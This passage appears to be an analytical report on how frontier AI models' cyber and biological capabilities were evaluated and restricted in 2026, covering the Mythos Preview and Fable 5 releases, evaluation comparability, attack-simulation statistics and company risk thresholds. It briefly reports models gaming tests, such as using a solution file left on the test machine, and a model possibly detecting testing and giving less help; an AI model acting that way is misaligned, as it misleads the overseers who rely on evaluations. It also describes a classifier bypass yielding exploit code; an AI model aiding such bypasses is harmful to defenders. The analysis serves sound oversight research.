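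Outside reviewers mostly confirmed that Claude Mythos Preview was a large advance in cyber capability. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes it as a step up over earlier models, although the journalist Tom Quinn reported that the institute couldn't determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems. Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks and estimated that the model was seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. It put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

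Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. At 21 organisations, reports of serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so people were also searching much harder. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

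Some sceptics thought Anthropic had raised a false alarm, since GPT-5.5 had similar scores and its launch caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI replied that some of the score comparisons used a weaker early version of Mythos Preview, and that others used tests on which both models scored near the maximum. The evidence on exploits seems to justify the restriction. It was also easier to justify because Anthropic was ahead. Holding back a model gives defenders time only until someone else releases an equally capable one, and even open-weight models were only months behind.

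### Fable 5: releasing the ability with protections

On 9 June, nine weeks after the April announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company had moved on from its view that no existing safeguards were sufficient. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the June release describes one model in two configurations, Fable 5 with extra protections and Mythos 5 with some of them removed for trusted partners. The underlying model was still dangerous; without the protections, it was modestly better than Mythos Preview at exploiting flaws.

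The protections had changed. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of staff working on them. Separate AI systems called classifiers now watched for requests about hacking, biology or chemistry, and passed them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The June decision depended on whether people could get past the classifiers, whereas the question in April had been what the model could do. Outside researchers spent over 1,000 hours in a paid search and found no universal jailbreak, meaning a method that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. But Anthropic disclosed that the UK's AISI had made progress towards one in a brief test. The arithmetic of passes also applies to tests of protections, because they can miss things.

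The biology results were more worrying than in April. Anthropic still judged the model to be below the higher threshold, but said this was much less clear than before. It also thought the unprotected version could significantly help well-resourced groups, so it sent most biology and chemistry requests, including many harmless ones, to the weaker model. On AI research, METR's outside testing was consistent with Anthropic's view that the model remained well below the company's human engineers.

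### An unplanned retest

Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from both models. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

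Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that a narrow bypass does not justify recalling a model, and that applying the same standard to every company would halt nearly all new releases. Anthropic then ran the Amazon researchers' examples on other models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same exploit code, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but interrupted harmless programming work more often. CAISI tested the old and new protections and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extremely strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

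Anthropic stood to benefit from this outcome, and according to its statement the government's letter gave no details of the concern, so the public record is one-sided. But the comparison with other models was the right test, because nobody could tell how much danger the bypass added without knowing what people could already do with rival models. If Anthropic had been the only developer, the same exploit code might have looked like a serious new threat.

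The dispute also showed that companies had rules about when to release a model, but no agreed rule about how serious a bypass must be before they withdraw one. Anthropic began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. Anthropic has kept separate public and restricted versions of its strongest models, and has begun to relax some of the limits. It now lets users of Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities, which Fable 5's classifiers were built to block.

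## What makes capability results comparable between developers

Anthropic ran the same examples on several companies' models to find out how much danger the Fable 5 bypass added. Published test scores seldom allow such a direct comparison. One developer may let its model use ten times as many tokens as a rival does, or report the best of five attempts where the rival reports the average. Two scores are comparable only if testers use the same tasks, grading, harness (the software, tools and instructions through which the model works), token budget and number of attempts, and keep safeguards either on for both models or off for both.

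### What testers have to hold fixed

Even tasks reported under the same benchmark name can differ. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's report on its o3 model, which included a score on ProtocolQA, a published biology benchmark. OpenAI had replaced the multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones to make the test harder and more realistic. The modified test may well be better, but its results can't be compared with another company's score on the original.

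Grading matters because models sometimes reach the goal in a way the testers didn't intend, for instance by finding a solution file left on the test machine. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If one developer counts such runs as successes and another excludes them, their scores will differ even if their models behave identically.

A harness can greatly change a model's ranking. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* describes a test in which the consulting firm Booz Allen told 18 American and Chinese models to break into a live corporate network. Only Anthropic's Claude Mythos completed the task. When the firm gave the 15th-ranked model a harness built for attacks, that model matched Mythos. This is one firm's result with one lower-ranked model, so it doesn't prove that a good harness always closes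 the gap. But a developer that tested its model without such a harness could badly underestimate what an attacker could do with it.

Researchers have studied the token budget most closely. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of cyber task that a leading model can complete 80% of the time, measuring length by how long a human expert would need. The estimate rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to 14 hours with 50 million. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a small budget cuts off the hardest tasks first and barely affects the easy ones.

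Extra tokens also help newer models more than older ones. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks and found that tests with a fixed token budget can increasingly understate what the newest models can do. They recommend publishing a curve of performance against tokens used, and comparing models over the same wide range of budgets. This is unnecessary for some tests, such as HealthBench, a set of medical questions on which every model's score levelled off within the usual budget. In a note, METR (2026) suggests that a raw score is fine if extra spending hardly changes it, but that a measure has to account for spending if the score keeps rising.

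Runs with equal token budgets can differ greatly in cost. AISI estimated that a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could make about 70 with DeepSeek. Testers who want to rank models by ability should probably match tokens, but matching spending would better show what an attacker with a small budget could do.

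The same model can look weak or strong depending on how many attempts it gets. If a model succeeds in 20% of attempts, it has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five, since 1 − 0.8^5 = 0.67. Two companies with equally capable models could therefore truthfully report 20% and 67% if one allowed a single attempt and the other allowed five.

Safeguards have a similar effect. When AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K3, they switched off the safeguards on the American models they compared it with. CAISI (2026) says this was to reduce refusals and measure the models' full capabilities. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. If the testers had left the American safeguards on, they would have been comparing Kimi K3's ability with the American models' tendency to refuse.

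### Uniform grading, flexible prompting

Government institutes from nine countries and the European Union belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose earlier name was the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Singapore, but not China. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the members completed their first guidance document in July 2026.

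*Best Practice*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends that testers always mark every model's answers by the same criteria and with the same graders. Whether they should also give every model the same prompt and settings depends on what they want to learn. A result from a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what the model could do with a better prompt.

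These two aims can conflict. Suppose model A scores 40% with a standard prompt and 45% with a prompt tuned to it, while model B scores 25% and 60%. A looks more dangerous with the standard prompt, but B does with tuned prompts. If a rule requires stronger protections at 50%, a regulator who used only the standard prompt would miss model B.

When testers can tune their prompts, a model's score depends partly on how hard they try. A company could spend a month getting the best out of its own model and an afternoon on a rival's. The network recommends that testers tune on about 70–80% of the tasks, report results only from the rest, and record every setting they tried. This stops them from fitting the prompt to the final test questions, but it doesn't ensure that every model gets the same effort.

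AISI chose comparability when it measured how far open-weight models trailed closed ones. It didn't tune its methods to particular open models, and it thinks that it slightly underestimated them as a result. McFadyen and colleagues also warn that a shared method doesn't guarantee that testers have drawn out everything a model can do. The sensible answer is to publish two scores, one from a common procedure for comparing developers, and one showing the best performance that testers could get, with an account of the effort they made. A decision about safety should rest on the higher one. (Neither score helps much if the model is deliberately doing badly.)

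The guidance covers only automated tests, which a computer scores. It leaves out uplift studies, tests of safeguards, propensity evaluations and most of the problems specific to testing agents, although the network says much of its advice applies to agents too. The omitted tests come closest to real harm, so the field still has agreed methods only for the easier tests. The members plan to work on agents next.

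They had already practised testing agents together in an exercise that AISI described in July 2025. Singapore's institute led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the British institute led those on cybersecurity. The members used open and closed models and took their tasks from public benchmarks. They focused more on the testing methods than on the scores, because earlier joint exercises had shown that small changes in method could greatly affect the results. The exercise was useful preparation for comparing developers, though it did not compare them.

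By February 2026 the network had agreed on several principles. Those listed in AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* include clear objectives, methods that others can repeat, and estimates of uncertainty. Members and company representatives had not agreed on how flexible a common report template should be or how much evaluators should keep secret.

### Results on "The Last Ones"

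AISI's simulated network attack, "The Last Ones", is one of the few dangerous-capability tests that the same testers have run on models from several American and Chinese developers. The model has to find weaknesses, steal login details, move from machine to machine and reach a protected database. Anterola and colleagues use the test to measure capability in their proposal for a common cyber threshold.

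These are the main results from 2026, all with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt:

| Model | Month reported | Attempts that completed the attack | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | April | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 | not given |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 | not given |
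| GLM-5.2 | July | none reported | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | July | 1 of 10 | 17 |
| Best American models | July | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 | 28.5 |

The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported AISI's first result for GPT-5.5 as 2 of 10. The figure changed to 3 of 10 in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May.

Mythos Preview has two rows because Anthropic gave AISI a newer version of the model after the first round of tests. Both versions have the same name, so a reader who saw only the name could quote either 3 of 10 or 6 of 10. The newer version also completed AISI's other simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. Testers therefore need to state the exact version they tested. For open-weight models, they should also name the company that hosted the model, because the network found that the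 same model may have materially different capabilities on different hosts.

The token limit determined whether any model could finish "The Last Ones". *More compute, more capability* reports that no model the AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. If AISI had stopped every attempt at 10 million, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 would both have scored 0 of 10, the same as much weaker models. At 100 million, the newer Mythos Preview finished more than half of its attempts. Even that limit was probably too low, since AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving at that point.

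Some of the older comparisons are based on fewer runs than a reader would guess from the graphs. AISI ran Claude Opus 4.5 and two other models 15 times each up to 10 million tokens, but only five times each up to 100 million. Their curves therefore average a third as many attempts at the highest token counts, where the differences between models matter most.

### How much ten attempts can prove

One success in ten attempts is enough to show that a model can complete the attack, but ten attempts give only a rough idea of how often it would succeed. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 3% to 56% for a model that completes 2 of 10 attempts and about 26% to 88% for one that completes 6, so the two ranges overlap a great deal.

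Fisher's exact test can be used to compare GPT-5.5's first result, two successes in 10 attempts, with the newer Mythos Preview's six in 10. If the models were equally good and the eight successes fell among the 20 attempts by chance, GPT-5.5 would get two or fewer 8.5% of the time. The chance of a gap at least this large in either direction is 17%. Researchers usually want that figure to be below 5% before they call a difference statistically significant.

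With GPT-5.5's later figure of 3 out of 10, the chance rises to 37%. The same calculation applies to the two versions of Mythos Preview, which also scored 3 and 6. The newer version may well have been better, especially since it also completed "Cooling Tower", but the scores on "The Last Ones" alone can't establish that.

If one model truly succeeds 20% of the time and another 60%, a test with ten attempts per model will find a statistically significant difference only about one time in four. Testers would need nearly 30 attempts per model to detect the difference four times out of five.

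The gap between Kimi K3 and the best American models is easier to establish. If the models were equally good, a gap as large as one success in ten against seven in ten would occur about 2% of the time, although one against six would occur about 6% of the time. The average number of steps, 17 against 28.5, includes information from failed attempts that a count of completions omits. CAISI and AISI also gave the models 41 tasks from ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, while the most capable models did so in 20 of the 41 tasks on average. Kimi K3 did worse on all three measures, so the agencies had good grounds for calling it significantly weaker.

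A score of zero needs the most care, because a developer might use it to justify a release. Zero successes in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate as high as 31%, since a model with that rate would fail all ten attempts 2.5% of the time. If the true rate is 10%, testers have a 35% chance of seeing no success in ten attempts, but an attacker who makes 20 attempts has an 88% chance of at least one. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%, testers would have to see 59 failures in a row.

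Running the model costs too little to justify stopping at ten attempts. At the $85 that AISI estimated for a run with Opus 4.6, 20 more attempts would cost $1,700, not counting staff and equipment. They would also take time, and evaluators often have little before a release. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that runs more attempts where the result is uncertain and stops where the estimate is already precise or stable. If testers used it on several companies' models, some models would get more attempts than others. The comparison could still be fair as long as the testers published uncertainty intervals with the scores and didn't simply report each model's best attempt.

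More attempts on one network can't show how a model would do on another. AISI had only two such networks in May, and even its larger set of short tasks had just six that would take an expert eight hours or more. Adding tasks would probably improve comparisons between developers more than repeating "The Last Ones" a hundred times, because a model may happen to be good or bad at one step.

### Reporting the conditions

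Outsiders can learn from comparing developers' results even when the tests differ, as long as the developers report what they did. STREAM (A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports) is a proposed checklist for such reporting. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it in consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The first version covers question-based tests of chemical and biological abilities.

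The checklist covers most of the conditions that can make scores differ. A report should give the number and type of questions, explain the grading, name the exact model version, and describe the safeguards in place and the methods used to draw out the model's abilities. It should also give the number of runs, the uncertainty in the scores, and a human baseline, or explain why there isn't one. It should state which threat the test relates to and which results, if any, would rule the dangerous ability in or out. In the last part of the checklist, on interpreting the results, the company should state its overall conclusion about the model, what evidence would prove that conclusion wrong, how much time it allowed for studying the results before release, and any notable disagreements about them.

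A company that followed STREAM couldn't easily present a score from a model with safeguards as if it showed the most the model could do. McCaslin and colleagues cite that practice as one way reports make models look less dangerous than they are. They compare their proposal to the reporting rules for clinical trials, which helped doctors judge drug studies they hadn't run.

STREAM measures only the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the test. A company could earn full marks for an honest account of an easy test run on a tiny budget. Two companies could also both comply and still have scores that can't be compared because they used different questions, though readers would be able to see why. Ranking developers requires common tests as well as good reporting.

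Some details are too dangerous to publish, such as questions that would help someone make a biological weapon. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer show these to an independent body, such as a government institute, and print its statement in the report. The public then has to trust that body's judgement, but doesn't have to rely on the developer alone.

### When a test stops separating models

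A test is saturated when the leading models score so high that it no longer tells them apart. AISI's short cyber tasks are nearly saturated. According to The Decoder, every leading model had solved all the basic tasks by February 2026. Mythos Preview then solved the six longest tasks on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Without the limit, success rates were so high that AISI couldn't calculate how long a task the best models could manage. AISI keeps the low limit to compare models over time, and accepts that the results understate what the models can do.

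AISI also built harder tests, including "Zero Energy", a simulated company network with stronger defences than "The Last Ones" and no deliberately planted way in. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), the network took five months to design, build and secure, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A true success rate as low as 74% could still produce 12 successes in 12 runs, but the jump from the older model is far too large to be luck.

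The two Astra models differ in speed and cost but not measurably in success rate. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Measuring time and cost can therefore keep a test useful after every attempt succeeds. Both also matter for security, because a faster, cheaper attack is available to more people and gives defenders less time to notice it.

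A mistake in the setup let the models reach protected parts of the network more easily than AISI intended. There was also no security team to respond to the attack, and the testers had turned off the models' safeguards. These conditions limit what the result shows about real companies, but models that all faced them can still be compared. AISI plans to correct the mistake in the next version and expects to test models from other companies (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). If it tests those models only on the corrected version, it will have to rerun the OpenAI models on that version to compare them.

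### Public tests and secret ones

Publishing a test lets every developer run it and lets outsiders look for faulty questions. But its contents can then end up in companies' training data. A model trained on the questions, or even on others in the same format, may score higher than its real ability warrants. The network therefore advises testers to consider keeping questions or answers private.

ExploitBench shows how quickly a public test can lose its value. In July 2026 it clearly separated GLM-5.2, at 24%, from Kimi K3, at 32%, and both from the best American models. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, an account of OpenAI's figures by the technology company noze, the model of that name later scored 100% on the public test but only 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The older flaws may have been covered in the model's training data, or the recent ones may be harder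 to exploit, and the two scores aren't enough to tell which. In either case, someone who saw only the 100% would overestimate the model's ability to exploit new flaws.

Keeping a test secret also prevents other researchers from checking whether the questions are sound, and a developer from repeating a result it disputes. In a piece for the network, Canada's AI safety institute argued for disclosing a test's purpose and methods but withholding sensitive datasets and details of how to get past safeguards. A government institute could also run one secret set of tasks on every company's models and publish the old tasks whenever it replaced them. Outsiders could then check the institute's past work without spoiling its current test.

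Some testers avoid the problem by asking models to find flaws that nobody knows about yet, so no company could have trained its model on the answers. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found and exploited several such flaws in widely used software, including some that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed. But Irregular is reporting the flaws to the people who can fix them, and once the fixes are public, a later model may learn the answers in training. To compare several developers' newest models this way, testers would have to run them all at about the same time.

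## Turning different company thresholds into a common minimum

Comparable scores don't lead to comparable protections as long as each company sets its own capability thresholds. In a July 2026 paper, Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum threshold for all developers, with one agreed way of measuring it. Any company could set a stricter one. The proposal starts from the thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind for hacking, biological weapons and automated AI research.

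### How the three companies word their thresholds

Companies rewrite their thresholds often. For biology and AI research, Anterola and colleagues quote version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy, but Anthropic had replaced that version twice by the time they published. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July. OpenAI's thresholds come from the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Its *Frontier Governance Framework* followed in May 2026, with risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons, manipulation and loss of control, but OpenAI (2026) still describes the older document as the foundation of its approach. Google DeepMind's wording here comes from version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework.

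| Danger | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | No threshold | High: automates whole attacks on fairly well-defended targets, or finds and exploits flaws that matter in practice. Critical: does this against hardened targets with almost no human help | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
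| Known biological or chemical weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use them | High: gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021 | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| New biological or chemical weapons | Can stand in for the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the laboratory work itself | No separate threshold |
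| AI research | Could replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | Delivers a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Has sped up AI progress substantially compared with the past |

The companies' thresholds differ most on hacking. OpenAI's depends on what the model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much harm would follow, so the same model could cross the first and not the second. OpenAI also has a Critical level, which has no equivalent at the other two companies. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI requires protections at that level even while a model is still in development, but a rival with the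 same results would have had no comparable rule to follow.

The companies' thresholds for known biological weapons are worded similarly, but the companies have reached different verdicts. In May 2025, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4 as having crossed its threshold, as a precaution. OpenAI did the same with GPT-5, although it had no definitive evidence. In November 2025, Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the company's threshold. The models may have differed in capability, but outsiders can't tell from these verdicts because the companies used different tests and degrees of caution.

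The threshold for new weapons shows how imprecise such wording can be. Anthropic admitted in April 2026 that, taken literally, its wording meant many existing models already gave "significant help" to people developing such weapons. In May it changed the wording, so that a model must now be able to replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists, perhaps a few hundred people, to meet the threshold. Anthropic says this better fits the threat it is worried about, and that may well be true. But it also means that a company changed a threshold by itself after finding that its models had arguably crossed it.

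Anthropic has had similar trouble defining a threshold for AI research. Its February policy referred to compressing two years of progress into one. Anthropic (2026) explained in April that it meant doubling the pace at which AI improves, though readers could also take the phrase to mean doubling researchers' productivity. The July version added a second comparison. Progress must now be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and also twice as fast as the best pace it sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. If AI's help only offsets a slowdown elsewhere, the threshold isn't met. Anthropic concedes that the threshold has been hard to make measurable.

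### What twelve frameworks share

The three companies' frameworks are among the more detailed ones. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) gives the full count for the 12 published policies, covering nine elements:

| Element | Policies that have it |
|---|---|
| Protections when a model is deployed | 12 |
| Oversight and accountability | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
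| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| A schedule for evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| A commitment to draw out a model's full capabilities in tests | 7 |

The last row is important because a threshold means little if a company can stay below it by testing half-heartedly. Magic and xAI have capability thresholds but no commitment to full elicitation. METR also found that each policy took a distinct approach, so two policies that both have "capability thresholds" may share little more than the term. The count covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which predates the February 2026 rewrite.

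*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. These scores measure what companies have written down, and a company may do more or less in practice. Criteria adapted from nuclear power also set a very high standard for a young industry.

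It is fairer to compare the frameworks with what AI companies already do. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. So most frameworks could improve a great deal by copying commitments that competitors have already made.

Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" that have no measurable definition. Two companies could both promise to keep risk "acceptable" and never discover that the levels of risk they accept differ by a factor of a hundred.

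### More dangerous than what?

Most thresholds for weapons concern uplift, but the companies measure it against different baselines. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI. In Anthropic's threshold for new weapons, the example baseline is access to the best models of 2023. Companies can also make a marginal-risk argument, which compares a new model with what their rivals already offer.

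The choice of baseline can decide the result. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 1% chance of success with the tools of 2021, 3% with AI models already on the market, and 3.2% with a new model. The new model more than triples the chance if the baseline is 2021, but raises it by only about 7% if the baseline is the current market. If ten releases in a row each raise the chance by 7% over the market at the time, it nearly doubles, from 3% to 5.9%, even though no company found that its own model made much difference.

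Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could let companies across an industry weaken their standards together. A fixed baseline avoids this, but it gets harder to recreate every year because researchers can't easily limit a control group to the internet as it was in 2021. A company also can't use a fixed baseline to judge whether withholding one more model would protect anybody, which was the issue in the dispute over Fable 5.

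Absolute and marginal risk are both worth reporting, as long as readers can tell them apart. Anthropic promises in its current policy to acknowledge significant absolute risk even if its own models add little to the risk others already pose. If a marginal-risk argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. A common minimum should specify the baseline for measuring risk, because otherwise developers could agree on a threshold's wording and still measure different things.

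### Converting thresholds into expected harm

To compare thresholds based on capability with thresholds based on harm, Anterola and colleagues convert both into expected harm per year. For each type of attack they multiply three quantities: the number of attempts, N; the chance that an attempt succeeds, P; and the harm from each success, h. They do this for a world with the AI model and for one without it, subtract, and add up the differences. They then multiply by a number s for how widely the developer releases the model:

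extra harm = s × the sum over attack types of (N₁P₁h₁ − N₀P₀h₀),

where 1 marks the world with the model and 0 the world without it.

One of the ten attack types in their calculation is ransomware against large companies, where criminals lock up a victim's computers and demand payment. They assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI, half of which succeed at a cost of $4 million each, for a total of $100 billion. They then suppose that anyone can use a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which leads to 10% more attempts, or 5,000. They assume 60% of these succeed, because Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts. The extra harm is 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion a year.

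This example applies the higher success rate only to the new attempts. If the existing attackers also used the model, all 55,000 attempts would have a 60% success rate, and the extra harm would be $32 billion.

Over all ten types of attack, the estimate for a model at this level comes to $67.9 billion a year with ordinary public access. The release conditions change it enormously:

| How the developer releases the model | Extra harm per year |
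|---|---|
| Anyone can download the weights | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone can use it through the developer's service | $67.9 billion |
| The same, with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Only vetted users have access | $0.32 billion |
| Only the developer's own staff use it | Less than $0.01 billion |

The dollar figures are very rough. Anterola and colleagues started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and chose the split between attack types to add up to that total. The multipliers for release conditions are their own judgments. The main calculation uses a 60% chance of taking over a corporate network, but multiplying the chances of success at each stage of an attack gives 8.4%. The figures also leave out what AI does for defenders. If defensive tools cancelled three quarters of the extra harm from phishing,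 fraud and simple malware, the total for public access would fall to $30.7 billion.

They are confident only that public access would cause more than $1 billion of extra harm a year. They take this reference figure from California's SB 53, but the comparison is loose because the law applies it to a single incident and they apply it to an annual total.

A bigger difficulty is that the calculation doesn't show where to put the threshold. It still gives $49.9 billion a year for a model that never completes "The Last Ones", nearly all from phishing and other simple crime, so much weaker models would also exceed a $1 billion limit. The method is more useful for working out what protections have to achieve. To bring $67.9 billion down to $1 billion, a developer would have to cut dangerous access to about 1.5% of its level under public release. An auditor could then ask how often criminals pass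 the identity checks or get round the filters, and compare the answers with that target.

### Hacking: a floor at the first completed attack

The proposed floor for hacking doesn't depend on those dollar figures. A developer would have to strengthen its protections if its model completed "The Last Ones" even once, with a budget of 100 million tokens, a fixed harness, and a number of attempts that testers had chosen in advance. Anterola and colleagues chose the first completion as the threshold because no model had managed one before 2026. They also think companies would find it harder to dispute a yes-or-no result than a threshold such as a 5% success rate, which somebody would have to justify.

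The floor applies only if the lower end of the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for a success rate, is above zero. This added condition is meant to keep one noisy run from deciding the outcome, but the rule gives the same result without it. The lower end is zero if the model never succeeds and above zero if it succeeds even once, because a model with a true success rate of zero could never succeed. For one success in ten attempts, the lower end of the 95% interval is the p that solves 1 − (1 − p)^10 = 0.025, which is about 0.25%.

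One lucky run is then enough for a model to cross the floor. A model that completes the attack 1% of the time has about a 10% chance of crossing it in ten attempts and a 63% chance in 100. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, so it would have crossed the floor.

To protect against luck, the condition would have to require the lower end of the confidence interval to exceed some positive rate. If that rate were 5%, a model would need three completions in ten attempts to cross the floor. GPT-5.5 would have stayed below it with its first reported result of two and crossed it with the later figure of three. That threshold seems too lenient for a model that had already carried out the whole attack twice. Since attackers can keep trying, it is reasonable to count a single genuine completion, and simpler to state that rule openly. Testers would still need to check that the model hadn't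 exploited a mistake in the test, because a confidence interval can't reveal that.

The number of attempts needs more attention than the interval. Anterola and colleagues want testers to fix it in advance, but don't propose a number. A shared threshold wouldn't be a common floor if companies used different numbers of attempts. A model that succeeds on 10% of attempts has a 59% chance of staying below the floor with five attempts, but only a 12% chance with 20.

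The proposed floor would have made a difference in April 2026. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High, added safeguards and started a trusted access programme. Anterola and colleagues judge that Mythos Preview also met OpenAI's definition of High. Anthropic, however, had no cyber threshold. The floor would have required both companies to strengthen their protections. Without it, Anthropic restricted its model voluntarily, and more tightly than OpenAI did.

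Kimi K3 is a harder case because its weights are already public. For open-weight models, the common minimum would work only if developers tested before release and if it applied to many more companies than the three whose wording it came from.

Anterola and colleagues also plan higher levels for models that find unknown flaws on their own and for models that carry out complete attacks on hardened targets. They would measure these two abilities separately because models improve at them at different rates. These levels are becoming more urgent. One group using teams of AI agents has reported 203 confirmed, previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source software, and OpenAI's Astra models have since solved AISI's better-defended "Zero Energy" network. That network might serve as a test for the highest level once AISI corrects the mistake in its setup.

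### Biology: similar wording, nothing to measure it with

The companies' wording is more similar for known biological weapons than for hacking, but Anterola and colleagues still could not propose a usable common minimum. They divide an attack into six stages, from planning and getting materials to delivery and avoiding detection. The chance that the whole attack succeeds is the product of the chances at each stage, given that the earlier stages succeeded. If an attacker has several possible routes, only one has to work, so three independent routes with a 10% chance each give a combined chance of 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

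A floor would need a test that leading models haven't saturated, that several organisations have checked, and that covers the whole chain. No existing test meets all three conditions:

- On the Virology Capabilities Test, the best models score about 52% and experts about 22%. There is still room at the top, and both OpenAI and Anthropic use it, but it covers mainly the practical knowledge needed at one stage.
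- OpenAI's long questions about biological threats are saturated, and they mostly concern planning.
- Anthropic's trials, which measure how much a model improves people's plans, come closest to covering the chain. Nobody else runs them, and outsiders can't repeat them.

The results of Anthropic's trials are also hard to interpret. Claude Opus 4 improved participants' scores by a factor of 1.82. Opus 4.5 improved them by a factor of 1.97, just under the factor of 2 that Anthropic had chosen in advance as a warning sign. Opus 4.6 helped slightly less than Opus 4.5. The groups were small and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so both the rise and the fall could be noise. Opus 4.6 might also have detected that it was being tested and given less help as a result.

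Researchers can check estimates of hacking risk against real break-ins. There have been almost no sophisticated biological attacks in modern times, so estimates of biological risk depend on asking experts how likely a hypothetical attacker would be to succeed. More experts and better interviews can make these estimates more careful, but there are too few past attacks to check them against.

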